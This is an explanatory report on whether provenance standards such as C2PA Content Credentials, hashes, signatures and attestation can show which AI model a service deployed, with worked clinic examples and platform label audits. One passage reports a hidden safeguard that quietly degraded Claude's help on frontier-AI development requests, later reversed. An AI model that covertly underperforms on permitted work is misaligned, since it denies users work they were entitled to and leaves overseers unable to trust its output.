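# Can provenance metadata standards support accountability for which AI models are deployed?

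## What would an overseer need to know about a deployed AI model?

A provenance record is a structured statement of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Two families of standards define how to write one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the specification for Content Credentials, which are signed records that accompany a photograph, video or other media and describe how it was made. Software engineers have their own standards for recording a program's components and build steps, and have begun to extend them to AI models.

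All of these standards started with files, but a deployed AI model is also a service that a company runs on servers. The people who might want to hold someone responsible for the model, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court, or the hospital that pays for it, usually see only its answers. These overseers need to know much more than the model's name.

### Product, model, weights, running copy

Suppose a clinic gives its patients an AI assistant that answers questions about their medicines. A software vendor built the assistant from an open-weight model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone can download. The vendor trained the model further on medical conversations, compressed it to make it cheaper to run, and hired a hosting company to serve it. The assistant then tells a patient to take the wrong dose,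 and a health inspector asks which AI model gave the advice.

The name on the screen identifies only the product, not the model behind it. The product also includes the chat window, the vendor's standing instructions, and any filters that check the questions and answers. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found far fewer definitions of "AI model" than of "AI system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the layout of the network), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. This distinction can affect who is blamed for harm. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material, because it found that the parts around the model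 had drawn out the behaviour. Laws such as the EU's AI Act also give model providers and system providers different duties.

The parameters are mostly weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, adjusted during training when the model makes mistakes. A large model has billions of weights, stored in ordinary files. One could therefore define a model's identity strictly, as one architecture with one exact set of weights, but companies mostly use model names more loosely. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes family names such as "GPT-5", which refer to a product line, from snapshot identifiers, which each refer to one fixed version.

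The last item is the running copy, which is the weights a server has loaded into memory at a given moment, together with the software that sends them requests. A host may run many copies in several data centres, and one of them produced the wrong dose. The inspector will probably have evidence about something other than that copy, such as an invoice for the product, a safety report on the model, or a file of weights on the vendor's disk.

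### How a name comes loose from its weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It changes the model's weights or adds a small file of extra ones, and it can change behaviour considerably. The clinic's vendor fine-tuned the downloaded model, so a safety report on that model may not hold for the assistant built from it. A model's lineage is the chain of base models, datasets and training steps that produced it.

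Quantisation, a common form of compression, is easier to overlook. An engineer rounds each weight to fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, with some loss of accuracy that depends on the model and the method. Most people would call the result the same model, although its weights are different. Hosts rarely tell customers about quantisation. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision at which it served each model. Together AI offered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq offered the same model without disclosing the precision.

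A provider can also replace the model behind a name without changing the name. Developers usually use a hosted model by having their software send requests to an API, and each request names a model. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases over nineteen months behind the name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All nine developers in their sample also offered dated or versioned identifiers, but only two published a list showing which dated version each undated name currently led to. Seven of the nine also ran a public chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which exact version it used.

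A router, which is software that decides which model handles each request, can break the link between a documented model and the one that answers. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) collects examples from vendors' documentation. Microsoft's Foundry platform has a router that analyses the prompt and picks a model, with settings that favour cost or quality. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, can switch to another model when the first is down, is over its rate limit or refuses the request. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) reports that on Vercel, a platform for web applications, a team's routing rules can change which model answers while the deployment keeps the same identity. If the clinic's host did something like this at busy times, the vendor could have complete and accurate paperwork for a model that had not given the advice.

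### Two cases from June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran separate AI classifiers alongside the model to detect potential misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened and that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. From the product name alone, an overseer could not tell which model had answered a Fable 5 request, or that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model.

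Those switches were visible to users, but Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that was not. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system card, the technical document released with the model. In it, Anthropic wrote that safeguards would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without switching models and without the user seeing it. There was an outcry, and a day later Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reported that the company had apologized and told the magazine WIRED it would make these safeguards visible. The hidden restriction is a harder case for an overseer than the visible switches, because a record that named only the model would have been accurate but would have omitted the restriction.

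By the autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed some frontier-development tasks among the requests that visibly fall back to another model, and the chat applications labelled each such answer with the model that gave it. Developers on the API had to opt in to the switching. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, if they did, the response named the model that produced it and normally marked the point of the handoff. This is a small provenance record for a single answer. It also seems to conflict with Abraham and Bucknall's remark in August 2026 that no provider in their sample disclosed route assignment in API responses. Their larger objection still holds, because the model name in a response is the provider's own assertion, and they found no public mechanism for confirming that the weights, instructions and filters behind it match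 the system that the provider had evaluated.

A developer may know much less than this about its own model once a customer has it. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that runs Claude among other AI tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought this principle had held. The Next Web objected that he could not know whether it had held without knowing what role Claude had played. After the interview, Amnesty International USA complained that the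 public still had no further information about AI's possible role in the targeting decision.

Better provenance records would have helped with only part of this. They could in principle establish which version of which model was running inside Maven that day. Determining what the model's output contributed to a decision would require usage logs, which a record of the model's origin and deployment would not contain.

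### What makes a record checkable

Anyone can type a statement about a model into a file, so the standards use a few tools from cryptography and computer security to make such statements more trustworthy.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing any bit gives a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A hash can therefore identify one exact set of weights, but it can't show whether two models are similar, because a model and its quantised copy have unrelated hashes. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, identifies every deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record which version they tested and return to it later. An outsider who can only send requests still has to trust that Replicate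 is running the version with that hash.

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign some data and that the data has not changed since. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the clinic's vendor signs the model's weights, the host can confirm that it received exactly the file the vendor signed. The signature is not evidence that the file is safe or that the vendor described it truthfully.

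A public key is only a long number, so the person checking also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a document in which a recognised authority states that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Certificates expire, and the authority can revoke one early, for instance if someone steals the private key.

A transparency log is a public list of signed events, built so that its operator can only add entries and outsiders can detect any later deletion or edit. If the vendor had to log every release, it could not quietly replace the entry for last month's release after a complaint. Entries could still be false, however, and any event that nobody submitted would be missing.

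"Attestation" has two meanings in this field. A supply-chain attestation is a signed statement about a file's history, covering how someone built a piece of software or a model, and from what. The clinic's vendor might sign one that names the base model, the medical dataset and the compression tool.

Remote attestation concerns the present state of a machine, and is the only one of these tools aimed at the running copy of a model. A processor with this feature hashes the software it loads and signs a report with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the report against the hash they expected.

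### Five tests

For the health inspector to get from a wrong dose to a responsible party, a record has to pass five tests:

1. It identifies the exact model, down to one set of weights.
2. It traces the model's lineage.
3. It matches what is actually running, and covers where and when.
4. An overseer can detect alteration, omission and lying.
5. The right overseer can read it.

Current platforms do poorly at recording a deployed system's exact identity. *From Traceability to Justifiability* surveyed 47 platforms, 27 of them for AI agents and model serving. Sixteen of those 27 recorded version names by default. None of the 47 recorded, by default, an identifier computed from the content of everything that shapes a system's behaviour. Only two offered something like it as an option, and both did so incompletely. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, nobody can alter a saved revision of an agent,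 but the revision refers to files by their storage addresses, and those files can change.

Model lineage is no better documented. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that only 13.6% of people who release models and 14.3% of those who reuse them reported using tools to track lineage. Respondents found the tools unreliable because information is scattered across platforms under inconsistent names. The clinic's vendor would have to piece together its base model's history from web pages, code repositories and papers.

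Abraham and Bucknall found the widest gap in matching safety results to the model that is running. Seven of their nine developers published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested, and even there some of the figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version they were using was the one in the safety report. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to providers keeping the weights and having sole control of the versions. Ordinary software projects keep a "lockfile", a list that pins every component to an exact version, but customers cannot do this for a model hosted that way. An overseer also needs to know the service and the date, because a model can be retired from one service before another. Anthropic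 retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service continued to list it until 10 September.

Alteration, omission and lying need different defences. A signature exposes alteration. Omission is harder to catch, and a transparency log helps only if someone is required to submit entries and someone else notices the gaps. Lying is the worst of the three, because a false statement with a genuine signature passes every cryptographic check. If the clinic's vendor signs a false declaration that the assistant runs the uncompressed model, the inspector will need evidence from outside the record to discover the lie.

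How much of a record someone should see depends on their role. A patient may want only the model's name, whereas an inspector needs its lineage, parts of which the vendor may regard as trade secrets. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, which can carry more detail for auditors than for users. The provider may withhold some fields but must mark that it has done so. An outsider without access to such records might test the model directly, but contracts can restrict this. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that a company could plausibly read as restricting it.

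## What do Content Credentials say about the model that made a file?

The clinic's vendor might also sell a tool that generates pictures for patient leaflets. A nurse asks it for a syringe filled to 5 ml, but the picture shows 10 ml, and nobody notices until the leaflets are in the waiting room. The inspector has better evidence than in the chat case, because the tool attached a Content Credential to the image file. But C2PA designed these records mainly for people who look at media, who need much less detail to judge whether a picture is real than an inspector needs to identify the model that made it.

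### How a manifest fits together

A Content Credential is made up of manifests, each containing assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) released in January, illustrates these parts with a camera that writes a manifest into each photograph it takes. An image generator does much the same with the images it makes.

An assertion is one statement about the file. C2PA (2025) counted 20 standard kinds and noted that anyone may define more. An ordinary manifest needs at least two assertions, an "actions" assertion and a "hard binding". The actions assertion lists what happened to the file, such as its creation or a later edit. The hard binding contains a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to that file alone. The hash skips the bytes where the manifest is stored, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

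The claim lists the location and hash of every assertion. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a readable export format for manifests, with separate lists for assertions that the signer created and assertions that the software only gathered from elsewhere. The distinction matters for accountability because a model name on the "gathered" list may have come from another company.

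Finally, the software signs the claim with the signer's private key and includes the matching certificate. If someone later changes a pixel, the file no longer matches its recorded hash. If they change the model's name in an assertion, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update that hash, the signature no longer verifies.

Checking software tests each of these links and reports the results separately. In the sample report in C2PA's export specification, the hashes match, but the report also lists a failure because the checker did not trust the signer's certificate. A file can therefore be intact even when its signer's identity is in doubt. C2PA acknowledges in an explainer that the checks cover only whether the information is well formed, unaltered and signed by someone on a known trust list, not whether it is true.

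### From "made by AI" to a named tool

The first action in a manifest is either "created", for something new, or "opened", for a change to an existing file. For a newly generated file, C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) requires the "created" action to include at least the time, a digitalSourceType and a softwareAgent.

The digitalSourceType is a category from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news-industry body. The value for the syringe picture is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model made the whole file without existing media as its main input. Other values cover photographs altered with generative AI and composites with at least one generated element. A website can use this field to decide whether to display an "AI-generated" label, but it does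 not distinguish between models, since wholly generated images from any two companies' models have the same value.

The softwareAgent is more specific. According to the white paper, it identifies the "Generative AI tool or system", and C2PA's example is a fictional text-to-image product, version 3.5. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, explains that the field has the same structure as the entry for the software that generated the manifest. That structure holds a name and version, and optionally an icon and an operating system. Because these details describe a program, a vendor could fine-tune the model behind its drawing tool, compress it, or route requests to a cheaper model at busy times, and the same softwareAgent could still be accurate.

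Even the tool's name can be missing when one company's application calls another company's generator. If the generator returns a picture without a manifest, the application can list the picture as an ingredient (an earlier file used to make the current one) and mark it as AI-made. In the white paper's sample, a background layer has a note that the signer declared it to be generative AI. An inspector reading that sample would learn that, according to the application, an AI made the background, but not which AI.

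C2PA credentials can give much finer detail about where a model changed a file than about which model made the changes. The white paper's examples record a rectangle of an image down to the pixel, three paragraphs of a PDF, and the replacement of a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video.

### The AI disclosure assertion

Version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, introduced an assertion specifically for models, called c2pa.ai-disclosure. Version 2.3 listed no similar standard assertion. The new assertion is optional, and a signer can link it to an action, such as the creation of the syringe picture, or to an ingredient. The table follows the white paper and a schema file that Google (2026) labels as matching version 2.4.

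| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| modelType | Required | A code for the type of model |
| modelName | Optional | A readable name |
| modelIdentifier | Optional | An identifier such as a web address or package name |
| contentProfile: humanOversightLevel | Optional | "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" or "human_validated" |
| contentProfile: scientificDomain | Optional | Subject codes, such as "cs.AI" |
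| contentProfile: metadata | Optional | Anything else the signer adds |

The only required field, modelType, is the least useful for identifying a model. Google's examples of a modelType are codes for ONNX and Flax, which are formats that many unrelated models share. C2PA also uses the field inconsistently. One example in the white paper gives the type as "diffusion", a technique for generating images, while another gives a code for a software library. The white paper's sample also places scientificDomain outside the content profile, whereas Google's schema has it inside. These are probably early problems, but an overseer who wanted to search thousands of manifests automatically would need companies to fill in the fields the same way.

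C2PA's description of the model part of the assertion as "full disclosure of the AI model(s) used" seems too strong, because a signer who supplied only "ONNX" would still meet the formal requirement. The white paper only recommends completing the optional fields where the information is available.

Even a fully completed assertion would not establish exactly which model made the file. The modelIdentifier might be the address of a web page, and the page's owner can edit the page or replace the files behind it. A hash of the weights would let anyone with access to the weights check whether they are the ones the assertion refers to, but neither the white paper's listing nor Google's schema has a field for one. A vendor could put a hash in the free-form metadata or define its own assertion for it, but other people's checking software would have no standard place to look for it.

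The oversight level might help a little in assigning responsibility. The inspector would learn from "Prompt_guided" that a person gave instructions for the syringe picture, and "Human_validated" would suggest that somebody approved it. But the schema has no dedicated field for who approved it, what they checked or whether they knew anything about medicine.

### The syringe picture's manifest

A manifest for the picture might look like this, with invented names and long values cut short:

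```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.actions.v2
    action:               c2pa.created
    when:                 2026-11-03, 09:12 UTC
    softwareAgent:        LeafletDraw, version 2.1
    digitalSourceType:    trainedAlgorithmicMedia
    relatedAssertions:    c2pa.ai-disclosure, hash 91c4...
  c2pa.ai-disclosure
    modelType:            c2pa.types.model.onnx
    modelName:            LeafletDraw Diffusion
    modelIdentifier:      pkg:generic/leafletdraw-diffusion
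    humanOversightLevel:  prompt_guided
  c2pa.hash.data
    hash of the image:    5be0...

CLAIM
  generated by:           LeafletDraw, version 2.1
  created_assertions:     location and hash of each assertion above

SIGNATURE
  certificate issued to:  the clinic's vendor
```

If the checks succeed, the inspector knows that the image hasn't changed since the vendor's tool signed it and knows which company is responsible for the statements in the manifest. According to those statements, an AI model generated the whole image from a prompt in LeafletDraw 2.1 on the morning of 3 November. Like the other statements, the date is the vendor's claim, unless the manifest includes a time stamp from an independent authority, which C2PA supports.

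The inspector can't tell from the manifest whether the vendor trained LeafletDraw Diffusion from scratch or fine-tuned a downloaded model. Nor can she tell whether the vendor compressed the weights, or replaced them on 2 November and kept the name. The manifest also doesn't show who hosted the model, which hidden instructions the tool added to the nurse's request, or whether the vendor tested this version on medical pictures.

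Still, this is an improvement on a product name alone. The inspector has a signed statement from an identifiable company about a particular file, and can ask that company for its release records for 3 November. If the company then names a different model, the inspector can ask why the manifest lists another. All of this requires the inspector to have the original file with the credential still attached. C2PA warns that its readable export format is not independently verifiable, so a printout like the one above would not be adequate evidence.

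The vendor also has some say over how much provenance data a file contains. The version 2.3 specification strongly encourages implementers to let creators and publishers control whether certain provenance data is included. A later signer can redact some assertions but must declare the redaction in the new claim. C2PA's reason is privacy, which makes sense for a photographer in a dangerous place, but the same freedom benefits a company that would rather not name its model supplier.

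### Prompts, settings and training data

A manifest can also hold what C2PA calls the generation recipe: the prompt, the reference images and the settings. The manifest lists each one as an ingredient with the relationship "inputTo", meaning that it was an input to a process such as running an AI model. In the white paper's example, the settings include a random seed (a number that fixes the chance element in generation), the number of generation steps and a "guidance scale" (which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt).

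The prompt could matter more to the inspector than anything else in the file. If the nurse typed "10 ml" by mistake, the model drew what she asked for, and the inspector would investigate the clinic instead of the vendor. The settings could also help, because someone with the same weights and software could try to generate the picture again and compare the two. But they would need to know which weights to use, and the manifest doesn't identify them exactly.

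Vendors have a good reason to leave prompts out, since a request for a leaflet might contain a patient's name or diagnosis. C2PA advises signers to get the prompt author's consent and follow privacy rules before they embed the text. The inputs are also hard to check. A plain prompt has no manifest, so checking software notes that its provenance is unknown. A reference image may have one, but according to C2PA's explainer, the new file usually doesn't contain the original image. The software therefore checks the image's credential when someone adds it and records the result, and later readers have to rely on that record.

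The July white paper's bolder proposal is to use the same "inputTo" relationship to refer to the dataset on which a developer trained the model. The standard assertion c2pa.hash.collection.data can store hashes for a collection of files, folder by folder. In C2PA's words, this "enables verifiable, hash-bound association between the generated asset and the training corpus."

The inspector can verify less than this suggests. Suppose the vendor lists a licensed collection of 40,000 medical drawings, with hashes. If it later gives her a dataset, she can recompute the hashes and confirm that it is the listed collection, file for file. This is useful in a dispute about copyright or patient privacy, where a company might be tempted to substitute a tidier dataset.

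But the hashes depend only on the drawings. The vendor could have trained the model on pictures copied from hospital websites, listed the licensed collection anyway, and passed every check. It could also have used both and listed only one. To connect the syringe picture to a dataset, the inspector would need evidence that a particular set of weights produced the picture and that training on this dataset produced those weights. The manifest provides neither, and it lacks a hash that the inspector could use to check that both pieces of evidence concern the same weights. C2PA describes a signed and precise declaration about training data. Whoever publishes a model can make a similar declaration in a record attached to the model's files, which seems a more natural place for it than every picture the model generates.

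### Answers and decisions without a media file

Content Credentials require some content to sign. The specification defines an asset as a file or stream of data containing digital content, and it counts data that a system generates on the fly as a file. Pictures, video, audio and PDFs all qualify. Text has been harder to handle. C2PA's 2025 white paper still listed text formats among those that could not contain a manifest, so the manifest had to be stored in a separate file or online.

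Version 2.3 added a method, described in its appendix, for embedding a manifest in unstructured text, and C2PA announced that manifests were now available in plain text documents. The method converts the manifest into invisible characters. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters persist through copying and pasting, and version 2.4 defines three methods: this one, one for structured text that uses comments and similar blocks, and one for web pages.

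The C2PA specification reserves invisible characters for cases where no other embedding is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library. *Embedded metadata in plain text*, a 2026 document submitted to the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital characters, argues that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that violates the rules for them. Developers who follow those rules strictly might reasonably hesitate to support it.

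The medicine assistant's wrong answer could in principle have carried a manifest, but only if the vendor had chosen to add one. With the standard fields, that manifest would have had the same gaps as the one for the syringe picture. Content Credentials are opt-in, and C2PA warns against judging a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has them. An inspector who finds no credential on a chat answer therefore learns almost nothing about where the answer came from.

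The format is least suited to recording decisions and actions. A model that moves a patient down a waiting list may change only a number in a database, and an AI agent might cancel a prescription by sending a command to another program. Either act could do more harm than a bad illustration, but neither necessarily produces a document or picture that anyone would think to sign. If the agent also writes the patient a letter as a PDF, a manifest can describe the letter, but the inspector will probably care more about the cancellation, and for that she needs the logs of the systems involved.

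### An open specification and an unfinished ISO standard

"Open standard" is a safer description of the C2PA specification than "international standard". C2PA used "open standard" when it announced its July white paper, but the paper itself uses "international standard". An industry coalition of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals develops the specification, and anyone may implement it without paying royalties. "International standard" usually means a standard issued by a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, after its members have voted on it.

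ISO has been working on a version numbered 22144. In early 2025, ISO's catalogue entry, *Authenticity of Information*, listed it as a Draft International Standard that members were considering. It was on a fast track. A positive vote would send it to publication, according to *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists.

The project then seems to have moved back a stage. An earlier copy of DIN's *Authenticity of Information*, a project page from the German standards institute, listed the document as a Draft International Standard. The later copy of DIN's *Authenticity of information* lists it as a committee draft, normally an earlier stage, without explaining the change. A companion standard for PDF files, ISO 32008, builds on ISO 22144. The voting and comment period on its committee draft closed in August 2025, according to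 ISS's *Authenticity of information*, a page from the Serbian standards institute. None of these pages lists a published standard.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes purposes such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. An inspector's case against a vendor could easily become one of these high-stakes uses.

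The version also affects what a record can contain. A company that signed an image under version 2.3 in February 2026 had no standard AI disclosure assertion for naming the model. The ISO draft that DIN lists dates from January 2025, more than a year before C2PA introduced that assertion. Unless ISO has since added it, a regulator who asked companies to follow the ISO text would get the signed manifest and the "made by AI" category, but no dedicated field for the model's name.

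## How often do Content Credentials survive until someone checks them?

The inspector could read the syringe picture's manifest only because she had the original file. If she had only a patient's screenshot of the picture from the clinic's Facebook page, she would have no manifest to read. C2PA's security document acknowledges that the design "does not offer any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests."

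The design protects against partial removal. A file that has passed through several tools can hold several manifests, and checking software will detect the deletion of one of them. But if someone deletes them all, nothing distinguishes the file from one that never had a credential.

### Why credentials disappear

Much of this loss involves no bad intent. When someone uploads a picture, the platform usually makes copies to suit different screens. Its software decodes the pixels, resizes and compresses them, and writes a new file for each copy. If the software wasn't programmed to handle manifests, the new files won't have them. An older draft of C2PA's guidance for implementers described this as common on social media. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it records only the pixels on the screen.

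If the platform copied the old manifest into the compressed file, the file would not match the hash in the manifest's hard binding. To keep the chain intact, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that lists the uploaded picture as an ingredient. That is more work than leaving metadata alone, and it makes the platform responsible for a statement of its own.

A missing credential therefore proves as little for a picture as for a chat answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion when it is absent. Most ordinary files still don't get a credential when they are made, and people who want to deceive can use open-source generators that don't add one. Absence would be informative only if nearly all generators attached credentials and nearly all platforms kept them.

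### Uploading AI files to see what happens

In October 2025, reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its credential mentioned both Sora and OpenAI, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the large platforms, all sit on C2PA's steering committee. One video can't show how often each platform removes credentials, but eight removals out of eight are unlikely to be chance.

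Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

Indicator counted labels, which are not the same as surviving credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also read a credential, display an "AI" label, and then discard the credential.

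For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the results still varied with the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) explained much of the pattern. A generator can put the digitalSourceType value for AI-made media in a C2PA manifest or in a file's ordinary, unsigned metadata. Meta AI used the ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google used manifests. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's. The two companies used different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software couldn't handle Google's more complex assertions.

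LinkedIn therefore labelled every file from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, while Pinterest labelled files from OpenAI and Meta. Each platform labelled 67% of the files overall, about what one would expect if it recognised two of the three generators.

For the latest test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signals that they were AI-made. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

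| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns cover different generators, and the September column covers very few files, so the changes should be interpreted cautiously. Instagram probably did improve somewhat, since it labelled both OpenAI files in September. But those files also had ordinary metadata, so it's possible that OpenAI changed the metadata it writes and Instagram still doesn't read C2PA.

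X doesn't disclose how it detects AI content. It labelled files made with its own Grok model and files from Google's Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. The latter three tools all used SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. X missed the files from Adobe and CapCut, which had verifiable Content Credentials but no SynthID. X may be relying on the watermark instead of Content Credentials, but a handful of files is too few to be sure.

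TikTok's results show why a platform's membership of C2PA should not be treated as evidence that it labels AI content reliably. On 10 July 2026, TikTok announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that the company had marked more than 3 billion videos as AI-made, using credentials, creators' own labels and watermarks. Ten weeks later, TikTok labelled none of the three test files from OpenAI and Runway, although both companies' tools had attached verifiable credentials.

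Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. TikTok consistently added new signals recording its AI label, including C2PA data, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. This helps the next viewer learn that AI made a video. But a record of TikTok's label does not replace the generator's original manifest, where an inspector would look for the name of the tool.

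Labelling is probably less reliable in ordinary use than it was for these uploads, because nobody had tried to hide where the uploaded files came from. The same researchers also searched for posts on subjects such as wars, floods and politicians, and identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label.

### How software can find a lost manifest

As a remedy, C2PA proposes keeping a copy of the manifest elsewhere and using the picture itself to find it. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it can still work after changes that would break the hard binding's exact hash.

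One kind of soft binding is a watermark, an identification number that the tool hides in the picture by slightly changing its pixels. The other is a fingerprint, a short value that software computes from the picture's general appearance, so that similar pictures have the same or similar values. Fingerprinting does not change the picture, but two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and somebody has to maintain a large database for comparison.

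For the patient's screenshot, recovery with a watermark would work like this:

1. The vendor's tool hides a number in the syringe picture and stores the manifest in an online repository.
2. The inspector's software detects the watermark, using a method on C2PA's list of recognised algorithms.
3. The software sends the number to a lookup service, which returns the identifiers of any matching manifests.
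4. The software fetches the manifest and displays it.

C2PA has specified a common interface for these lookups, so that one company's checking software can query another company's repository. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes such a service for files marked with the TrustMark watermark. A newsroom could also run a private repository. If one of its older editing programs dropped a photographer's manifest, software used later in the workflow could recover the manifest and list it as an ingredient in the published version.

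Soft binding also helps when a file has the wrong manifest. The software can recover the stored one and compare the two.

AI companies have started to combine metadata with watermarks. In May 2026, OpenAI added the SynthID watermark to its generated images, which already had Content Credentials, and later extended it to audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a watermark can be more durable than metadata but holds less information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that a watermark is most useful when it reconnects a file to a fuller record, rather than only repeating the same claim.

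### Microsoft's 60 combinations

A recovered manifest may still belong to a different version of the picture. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out when a checker could be confident that it had the right manifest. They assumed that a company had generated and signed a file on well-protected servers, and that the file's watermark and fingerprint both pointed to a stored copy of the manifest. They then listed 60 combinations of results a checker might get after various errors and attacks.

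Only 20 combinations justified high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed and that its assertions were unchanged. The study's full list breaks down as follows:

| What the checker finds in the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A manifest that matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| A manifest that does not match the file | 22 | 2 |
| No manifest | 22 | 2 |

The "20 of 60" result comes from an analysis on paper, and some combinations are much more common than others, so it does not mean a one-in-three chance of success. Young and colleagues expect that, until C2PA is more widespread, checkers will find no manifest, watermark or matching fingerprint for most files.

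Only four of the 20 high-confidence combinations depend on the watermark, and all four require the file's hash to match the hash in the recovered manifest. A watermark may survive a screenshot or a platform's compression, but both produce a new file with a different hash, so by Microsoft's standard the recovered manifest would warrant only low confidence.

C2PA is more optimistic in one of its examples, in which a viewer recovers a manifest from a screenshot on social media and concludes that AI made the image. The two positions are compatible, because a watermark can be good evidence that a generator made a picture without being good evidence that the picture is unchanged. The inspector needs to show that the picture is unchanged, because otherwise the vendor could admit that LeafletDraw made it but argue that it originally showed 5 ml and somebody later changed it to 10 ml.

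A fingerprint might not resolve this dispute either. Young and colleagues note that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The inspector would need to compare the screenshot with a stored copy of the original, or at least a thumbnail. Storing these images makes a repository more expensive.

Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, but that companies consider giving forensic investigators the weaker ones. This seems right for the syringe case. A low-confidence match would be a poor basis for a public accusation, but the inspector could use it to decide which vendor to question and which records to ask for.

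### When a signal gives the wrong impression

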